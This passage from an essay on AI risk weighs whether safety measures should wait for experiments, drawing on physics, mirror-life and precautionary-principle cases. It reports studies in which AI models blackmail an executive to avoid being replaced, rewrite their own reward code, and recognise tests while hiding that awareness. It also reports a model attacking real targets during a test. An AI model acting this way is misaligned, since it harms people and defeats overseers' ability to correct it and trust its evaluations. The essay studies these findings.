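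Someone with a false theory can say "we could not safely check" as easily as someone with a true one, so a sceptic could object, with some justification, that this excuses any lack of evidence. However, researchers can safely check many of the abilities that an escape would require, and those checks can come out negative. In one of the two replication studies, Black and colleagues found that models still fell short on the tasks that make up replication.

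### An experiment with blackmail

One of the 19 studies, *Agentic misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), placed 16 leading models in a situation designed to tempt them. Each model handled email at a made-up company. In the best-known version, the model had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told it to use the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

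Uuk and colleagues point out that the scenario gave the model only one way to protect its goal, and that way was harmful. The model may have treated the emails as a puzzle with a single solution, rather than acting to preserve itself. Some models also justified their actions by citing the company's interests, not their own. The raters disagreed about what the experiment measures. As a test of strategic deception, one graded it "reasonable", another "proceed with caution" and the third "insufficient". This was the only three-way split in 75 grades.

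Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticize this kind of research more broadly, comparing it to 1970s studies in which psychologists taught apes to sign and then saw language in what may have been imitation. They argue that AI researchers are similarly quick to see a plan behind a model's output, without the theory or controls to support that interpretation.

Lynch and colleagues reply that the artificial setting may have made the models look better than they are. In one variant, they had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded it was in a test. If models behave better when they recognize a scenario as a test, a more convincing scenario should produce more blackmail.

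This is a strong reply to the charge of play-acting, but it is not conclusive because the experimenters did not control what the model believed. The runs in which it took the emails seriously might have been ones in which it was already likely to blackmail someone. The reply also does not address the other criticism. An AI in a real office can usually complain to someone or do nothing, so the 96 percent figure is not an estimate of how often office assistants will blackmail people. The experiment does show that a model can harm people without being told to, even after ordinary safety training.

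### When the model suspects a test

The difference between 55.1 and 6.5 percent is a problem for every test that a model passes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Older models could already tell the two apart. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) separated test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

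Newer models consider far more openly whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. A model that considers this may not behave differently as a result, but few testers can now assume that a model believes their scenario is real.

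A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a good result as evidence more than a bad one. Suppose that a dangerous model misbehaves in 80 percent of the runs it believes are real, that a safe model does so by mistake in 5 percent, and that neither misbehaves when it suspects a test. The table shows how the result of one run changes the odds that the model is dangerous.

| | It misbehaves | It behaves well |
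|---|---|---|
| The model never suspects a test | Odds rise 16-fold | Odds fall almost 5-fold |
| The model suspects a test in 9 runs out of 10 | Odds rise 16-fold | Odds fall by about 8 percent |

If the models can suspect that they are being tested, the dangerous one misbehaves in 8 percent of all runs and the safe one in 0.5 percent. The ratio is still 16, so misbehaviour is as strong a sign of danger as before. But a dangerous model now passes 92 percent of the time and a safe one 99.5 percent, so a pass hardly distinguishes them. Testers would need about 20 clean runs to get as much reassurance as one gave before. Even this assumes that the model's suspicion comes and goes at random. If it recognises a certain kind of test every time, no number of clean runs of that test is evidence that it is safe.

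Throwing out the runs in which a model mentions a test may leave in runs where it recognized the test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, quotes AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The model's predecessor had identified fewer tests and disclosed its awareness more often. Apollo Research (2026), a company that studies deception by AI, expects more capable models to get better at concealing what they have noticed.

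The calculation leaves out one way suspicion weakens a bad result as evidence. A model may do something terrible because it thinks nobody real is involved, as a person might in a video game. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same series, tried to attack people outside the exercise during an AISI test. When they recreated the test in simulation, the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

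If a model behaves badly because it believes, for bad reasons, that it is in a simulation, that belief is a poor excuse and would be just as dangerous outside the laboratory. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right. Comparing the behaviour to harming characters in a video game would be a good defence of a model that reliably behaved well once it knew people were real, but Mythos 5 did not reliably behave well in that situation.

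Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested. The clean runs are consistent with both explanations.

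To decide between them, testers would have to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong user called cheema complains that Anthropic has hardly begun to do this. The company examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But it published little about how that awareness changed the choices. If suspicion mostly made the model more careful, the audits overestimated how carefully it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

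Another remedy is to make tests more realistic by giving the model real tools and real internet access. The model is then less likely to detect that it is being tested, but the test is more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that tests led to real intrusions in 2026, so an experiment can cause the harm it is meant to measure. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet access and could monitor the tests as they ran. It needed safety measures for the experiments before it could continue collecting evidence, much as the sceptic's opponent had argued on LessWrong in 2014.

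### From a result to a stronger system

A positive result shows that a behaviour is possible in a system built and trained in a certain way. For example, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating. Some of the models then rewrote the code that determined their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did it in less than 1 percent of trials, but further training against cheating did not get rid of it. A developer who trains a stronger system by similar methods therefore needs a reason to expect it to behave better. The rate does not carry over to stronger systems, because it depends on tasks that Denison and colleagues invented, and a stronger system might cheat more often, or understand better what its developers want and cheat less.

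The value of a negative result depends on whether the model was unable to do something or just did not do it. If skilled testers try hard to make a model perform a dangerous task and it fails, that is good evidence that this model is harmless in that respect. The evidence stops applying as models improve. The only pair in the collection with a "highly" label was a negative one. In it, Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that models failed at tasks that required them to reason about their own situation. That finding is not a sound basis for judging a model that considers in 96 percent of runs whether it is being tested, even though the two experiments measured slightly different things.

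Evidence that a model could have misbehaved but chose not to is weaker from the start. AISI tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found no sabotage. It called this encouraging, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A weak model with bad intentions would misjudge its chances and get caught, while a stronger one would wait. So the good behaviour of weak models is least informative about the stronger models that people worry about most.

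If no one has run an experiment, the lack of a result should usually leave our beliefs unchanged, because it is equally likely whether or not the danger is real. For example, the two studies of self-preservation both put models into sudden crises. Neither tested whether a model would quietly hide its abilities or gather resources over a long period, which the argument from goal-directedness would lead us to expect of a capable system. Similarly, nobody has ever demonstrated an AI takeover, but that would also be true if one were coming. When researchers have searched hard for something they could have found, not finding it is a negative result, with the same strengths and weaknesses as any other.

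All these inferences also depend on how closely the later system will resemble today's, and OpenAI and LeCun disagree about that. If LeCun is right that it will be quite different, he can dismiss the blackmail experiment, but he must also dismiss the billions of harmless conversations people have had with chatbots as evidence that it will be safe. The later system does not exist yet, so experiments on existing ones cannot settle who is right without a theory of what carries over. Premise 3 rules out such a theory, and without one, the experiments the sceptic asks for are evidence only about the models tested.

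## Safety judgments made from theory before any trial

Premise 3 is that experiments can supply the missing knowledge and that nothing else can. We can check the second claim against cases where scientists had to decide whether an experiment was safe before anyone ran it. Physicists did this for the atomic bomb and for two particle colliders, and biologists are doing it now for an organism that nobody has made.

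### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, before anyone had built a working nuclear reactor, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Arthur Compton, who led part of the American bomb project, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk this, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. A physics forum user called undefined314 quotes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

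Before the first bomb test in 1945, the physicists had satisfied themselves that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The sceptic on LessWrong said that scientists ruled out ignition only once they had working designs. That is true of the full report, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946.

The argument compares how fast fusion would add energy to a region of hot air with how fast the region would lose it. Electrons in very hot air give off radiation as they pass near nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. If the region loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

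The physicists could calculate the losses from well-tested theory. The gains depended on how often two nitrogen nuclei react when they meet, which nobody had measured, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every encounter causes a reaction and that each reaction releases about as much energy as any likely one could. They also asked whether fragments from one reaction could set off others. Existing measurements showed that neutrons react with nitrogen at most about a sixteenth as readily as the physicists had assumed nitrogen reacts with itself.

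Even on these assumptions, the losses were larger than the gains, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter, to around a factor of two at roughly 100 billion degrees. The physicists had two further reasons not to worry. A bomb would have to heat more than about 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature, which was far beyond any bomb then planned. In a region that large, the radiation would also hit electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy, through an effect that Compton had discovered.

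The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory. Countries have since exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without setting it on fire, including a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961.

So premise 3 is false as stated, because physicists gained this knowledge without testing whether a bomb would ignite the air. A weaker version still holds, because they could not have done the calculation without earlier experiments on radiation and atomic nuclei.

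### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the report, weapon designers at the same laboratory seriously underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo test, held in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, but the bomb yielded 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*). Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

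The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce fuel for fusion and lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion also broke up the lithium-7, which produced more fuel. The designers understood the general theory but had left an important reaction out of their model.

The ignition calculation was easier to get right in one respect, because Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that the gains were smaller than the losses. They could therefore replace an unknown quantity with its worst possible value, whereas the Bravo designers needed the actual yield. But worst-case values don't protect against leaving a reaction out of the calculation, as the Bravo designers did, and the ignition report could have made the same mistake. If it had underestimated the gains by as much as the designers underestimated Bravo's yield, its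 margin at the highest temperatures would have disappeared, and its conclusion would have depended on the two further reasons.

Bravo is good evidence for the sceptic, since it took a test to reveal the mistake about lithium-7. But the test irradiated people, and although the world could recover from that, it could not have recovered from a test that set the atmosphere's nitrogen burning.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

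Suppose that a careful report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the figure in the report, 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. This gives

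P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed.

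| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be. It may be tiny, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If an engineer makes an arithmetic mistake in showing that a bridge will stand, the bridge will probably stand anyway. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

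People doing serious work make mistakes more often than once in a billion attempts. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. These figures don't show how often a physicist's safety report is wrong, because more people check such a report than check a typical dose.

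In general, doubt can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own argument. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the probability is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

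A second argument can help a lot if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example falls to one in a billion. But independence is as hard to establish here as it was for the backup programs that failed together, because physicists who learned from the same textbooks may overlook the same thing.

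### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State started in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva followed eight years later. Both smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that this could destroy the Earth in one of three ways:

- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
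- **Strange matter.** A collision might create a small clump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it has consumed the planet.
- **Black holes.** A collision might create a tiny black hole that grows.

Physicists replied that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon and the stars are still there. A supporter of premise 3 could count this vast number of harmless collisions as experiments, but nobody needed a working collider to learn from them.

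Cosmic rays hitting the Moon serve as natural trials of RHIC, but they don't match its collisions exactly. A clump of strange matter made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would be moving fast and might fly away before it reacted with anything. Two beams that collide head-on could leave a clump almost at rest, with time to react. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any resulting clumps, new stars would absorb them, and a dangerous clump would destroy its star. From the observed number of exploding stars, they calculated that the risk from RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument.

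The safety argument for the RHIC particle collider had a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only live where their planet has survived. Even if particle collisions often destroyed planets, the survivors would still find their own planet intact, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The correction strengthened the case for safety, but RHIC had already been running for five years, and the physicists who started it had not known whether correcting the gap would strengthen or weaken that case.

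Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano guarded against such mistakes in their 2008 review of black hole risks at the LHC by making three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to be possible. They first argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once, as several theories predict. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones made by cosmic rays, with visible results long ago. If that was also wrong, neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. Any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars too, but astronomers can see that they are old.

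*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once said in a talk that the probability was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may be a correct result of the calculation, but it isn't credible as an overall probability, because nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

The physicist Adrian Kent complained in 2004 that his colleagues had been careless about how small a risk must be to be acceptable. A bound of 2 in a billion on the yearly risk of killing everyone allows a risk of 2 in 100 million over ten years. With 6 billion people then alive, that is an expected loss of up to 120 lives. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent compared the bound with government limits for radiation and concluded that a consistent policy would require a much lower risk, even if it ignored future generations. He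 wanted society to agree on the acceptable risk in advance, with experts who had no stake in the experiment taking part.

The bound of 2 in a billion was an upper limit, not an estimate, and most physicists thought the real risk was zero. Kent's point still applies to anyone who presents that limit alone as sufficient reassurance. Ord and colleagues made a similar calculation for the LHC. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified such a low number and that the safety report should not settle the question. This seems too harsh on the black hole review, since each of its arguments was there in case the previous one failed, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who would have relied on a single chain of 30 steps.

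Both machines have run without disaster, but this supports the theory much less than it seems to. By the rule of three, 25 safe years at RHIC rule out only an annual risk above 12 percent. A disaster would also have left nobody to observe it. Any confidence that the risk is below one in a billion has to come from the theory and the cosmic-ray evidence.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It cannot evolve from existing life, because evolution would have to flip all of these molecules at once, but scientists might one day build it.

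In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that there was a serious risk. The warning, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, makes four main claims:

1. Mirror bacteria could find food. Some ordinary bacteria, such as *E. coli*, grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions should too.
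2. They could get into the body. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them away.
3. The immune system might not clear mirror bacteria. Immune cells recognise invaders by shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that these cells need, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
4. Little would stop them outdoors. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

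Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out that a mirror bacterium would kill a large share of many plant and animal species, including humans. They do not think safeguards would help enough. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, or someone else could remove the safeguard on purpose. They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good medicines and cannot reproduce.

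Like the physicists, these biologists rely on earlier experiments and on a theory that connects those experiments to the new case. But they have no equation that compares gains with losses, and they give no probability. Nobody knows whether an immune system that handles a mirror protein badly would also fail against a living cell with thousands of kinds of mirror molecule. Arguments from today's AI to later AI face a similar doubt about whether experimental results carry over to the new case.

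The chemist David Perrin cites that weakness in arguing against the warning. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror bacteria to be less dangerous than the drug-resistant germs that evolve naturally. At a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), some participants asked whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild at all, and one said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

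Perrin's point about antibiotics is the easiest to answer. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also says that a few existing antibiotics should work and that researchers could develop new ones, but it says it is doubtful that anyone could treat every affected species and the environment. His point about immune responses is more serious, and settling it will require more data.

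Biologists can collect much of that data safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules and testing which antibiotics depend on handedness, without making anything that reproduces. BBC Science Focus reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for such work. These experiments can make the whole warning much weaker by showing that one of the four claims is false, but they cannot fully confirm it, because that would require the experiment the warning is meant to prevent.

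Ord's formula also implies that a warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong, whereas a reassurance that a risk is one in a billion is worth little if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that the warning about mirror bacteria is sound, that a mirror bacterium would then have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise it would be harmless. Creating one would still carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Not every frightening story justifies action, since many deserve a probability far below 10 percent and acting on them may mean giving up a lot. Avoiding mirror bacteria means giving up unusually little, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways.

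### What scientific and international bodies have decided

Institutions have responded quickly to the prospect of mirror organisms, which do not exist and may be 10 to 30 years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work. In February 2026, the WHO said that catastrophic harm was plausible and the likely benefits were few. The following month, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* urged countries to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

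The United States went furthest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) describes a new White House policy that forbids federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous research, including mirror life. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years. The policy does not yet cover private funding, and extending it would require a law from Congress. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes a group that is drafting recommendations on where to set limits.

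Scientists still disagree about how early to stop. One possible limit is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. It would make mirror molecules easier to manufacture, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should not be set just short of disaster, because then even a small step past it would put the world at risk. He also said that if people wait too long to discuss the question, the research will already have happened. However, a participant in the National Academies workshop thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

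It is hard to accept that all these measures are unjustified because nobody has a working mirror bacterium to test, as the experiment-first argument implies. The funding bans limit an activity, so justifying them requires some reason to think mirror bacteria are dangerous, but not knowledge of how a safe one would work. Experiments on the bacteria's components have provided that reason. The weaker objection that the evidence is still thin is reasonable, and it is a reason to run more experiments on the components.

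### Does AI have a theory that could play this part?

Physicists could judge the risks of the bomb and the colliders in advance because they had laws that had held in every earlier test, worst-case values for what they had not measured, and natural events to compare with. AI researchers have some theory, but it is much less useful for judging safety in advance.

The most reliable laws in machine learning are probably scaling laws, which relate a language model's average error in predicting text to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These laws have held across many orders of magnitude, but they predict only average error, and a small drop in that average does not show whether a model will resist being switched off. Statistical learning theory can sometimes give an upper limit on how often a system will make mistakes on new data, but it usually assumes that the new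 data comes from the same source as the old. An AI that acts in the world will meet situations unlike its training, including some it has caused.

A mathematical proof that an AI is safe would be better, if anyone could produce one. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, explains why even a proof might fail. A programmer could prove that a program never changes a certain cell of computer memory. But an attacker can change that cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. The proof is correct for ideal memory, but the real chip doesn't behave that way. In the terms of Ord's formula, the calculation is right but the model is wrong, as with Castle Bravo.

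Worst-case assumptions are also less useful for judging the safety of AI. Konopinski and his colleagues could assume that nitrogen was as reactive as possible and still find that the air would not burn. If we assume that a future AI is as capable and hostile as possible, we find no comparable limit on the harm it could do. The laws of physics limit any computer, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a large data centre on hundreds of millions, so those laws give no reason to expect AI to stop near the human level. The method does work for weak systems, such as a chess program that can only make moves.

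Cosmic rays have struck Earth and other bodies in space at higher energies than particle colliders reach, without destroying them, which is evidence that colliders are safe. There is no similar evidence for AI, because we can't observe other planets where superintelligent machines were built and check whether they caused harm.

Without such a theory, nobody can give the assurance about superintelligent AI that physicists gave about the LHC, but that doesn't mean the AI would be deadly. The two MIRI researchers accept small risks and don't demand a proof of safety, but they write that if people rush ahead, "we will predictably all die". That prediction also needs a theory of how future systems will behave, and the argument from goal-directedness supports it only if those systems have lasting goals of their own. The lack of a reliable theory should make people less sure of both disaster and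 safety.

### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark, who helped correct the collider argument, wants AI developers to make a safety calculation like Compton's. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports his proposal that any company building superintelligent AI should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. Tegmark's own estimate is 90 percent. He hopes that if several companies calculate the number by an agreed method, the results will create political pressure for safety rules.

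The comparison gives Compton slightly too much credit. According to PC Gamer, he approved the first bomb test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, gave the figure as three in a million, about nine times higher. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's report contains neither number. They compared energy gains with losses and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect ignition, and it is unclear how anyone could have derived odds from that.

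In 2025, Tegmark and three of his students modelled human control of AI as a contest in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They rated the players as chess players are rated, by how often they win, and measured how well language models did in four games. From these results, they estimated that a supervisor rated 400 points below the system it watched would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debate and less than 14 percent of the time in each of the other three games, one of which involved finding deliberate faults in computer code.

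The main objection is that the inputs to such a calculation are guesses. Anyone making it has to assume how much stronger the future system will be, and that supervising it will resemble these games. Compton's physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but they knew the most the reaction could contribute, whereas nobody knows the largest possible gap between a superintelligent AI and its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about numbers with no reliable method behind them applies too, because the games provide a method but no reason to think it measures the right thing.

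*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough numbers. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed judgments, and they still have to make a decision if they refuse to choose a number. That is true, but the *Challenger* engineers had more evidence than AI forecasters have. They had inspected damaged seals from earlier flights, and there has been no near-escape by a superintelligent AI for forecasters to study.

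Ord's formula shows when a Compton constant would be useful. Suppose a developer calculates a one in a million chance of losing control. If there is a 10 percent chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 10 percent chance of losing control if it is, the overall risk is about 1 percent, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Now suppose the developer calculates a 90 percent chance, and the calculation is as likely to be flawed as not. With the same 10 percent chance of losing control if it is flawed, the overall risk is 50 percent, still far too high to go ahead. So a government could treat a high Compton constant as a reason to stop, but it should not accept a very low one as permission to proceed until independent experts have checked the argument behind it.

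## When precaution is justified without proof of harm

Premise 4 of the experiment-first argument is that the drawbacks of safety measures outweigh their benefits if people adopt them without experimental knowledge. People who reject this premise usually appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for handling serious but unproven threats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the idea as "better safe than sorry". Cases like asbestos make the principle appealing, because by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Kaivanto (2025) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that some interest groups in debates about AI invoke the precautionary principle, while others invoke a rival "innovation principle".

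### Three versions of the principle

The many wordings of the principle come down to three claims:

1. Uncertainty does not excuse inaction. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage may be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.
2. Uncertainty justifies action. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of environmentalists wrote that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect.
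3. Whoever creates the risk has the burden of proof. The Wingspread group added that this burden should fall on the proponent of an activity and not on the public.

The experiment-first argument contradicts even the mild Rio version of the precautionary principle, because its premise is that missing knowledge is a sufficient reason to do nothing. Its supporters could reply that the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures and that, by premise 4, no early measure is cost-effective. But they would have to show this for each measure, which is hard if nobody knows the size of the risk, as premise 2 states.

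The Rio version is therefore enough to reject the experiment-first argument as a general rule, but not to justify a particular measure. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the Rio idea a "meta" principle. It rules out ways of making decisions that let uncertainty prevent action, but it doesn't determine whether a government should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water. Similarly, a government could accept the principle and still reject every proposed limit on AI.

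The Wingspread version requires action but doesn't specify how much. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows a list of possible responses from his colleague Richard Stewart. A government might add a safety margin, require the best available technology, or ban the activity until its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds a milder response, a duty to tell people about the risk.

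The effect of placing the burden of proof on developers depends on what they have to prove. If they must show that a superintelligent AI will certainly do no harm, no amount of testing could meet the standard, so the rule amounts to a ban. The burden may be quite light if they only have to answer the best-supported objections.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He thinks this version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, and he considers that a worse problem than the ruinous expense critics usually object to.

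Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. In each case both choices carry a possible risk to health, so the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both.

Sunstein gives the example of a proposal to lower the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between six and just over a hundred lives. Some researchers agree with the Wildavskys that regulatory spending causes deaths by making people poorer. One careful study estimated one death for every $15 million spent, which would mean about 13 deaths a year from the arsenic rule. Sunstein doesn't vouch for this number, but under the strong version of the precautionary principle, a plausible possibility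 of harm is enough to count against the rule. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that small water companies would close and their customers would dig wells containing even more arsenic.

A strict limit on AI has similar side effects. It might delay new medicines or let a less careful country take the lead. A government that followed the strong version could neither allow advanced AI nor restrict it.

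Sunstein thinks people seldom notice this because they look at one danger at a time. They also feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to trust nature more than new technology. So opponents of genetically modified crops worry about ecological damage and forget the people who could have had cheaper and healthier food.

Sunstein accepts the Rio version. He considers it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. He also doesn't object to paying something extra for safety. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is $19.80.

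Steel explains that limiting the precautionary principle to dangers above some threshold of evidence isn't enough to repair it. The side effects of a precaution may also pass the threshold, and then the principle again recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. Critics therefore argue that the principle's defenders must choose between weak versions that are trivial and strong versions that contradict themselves.

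### Gardiner's restricted principle

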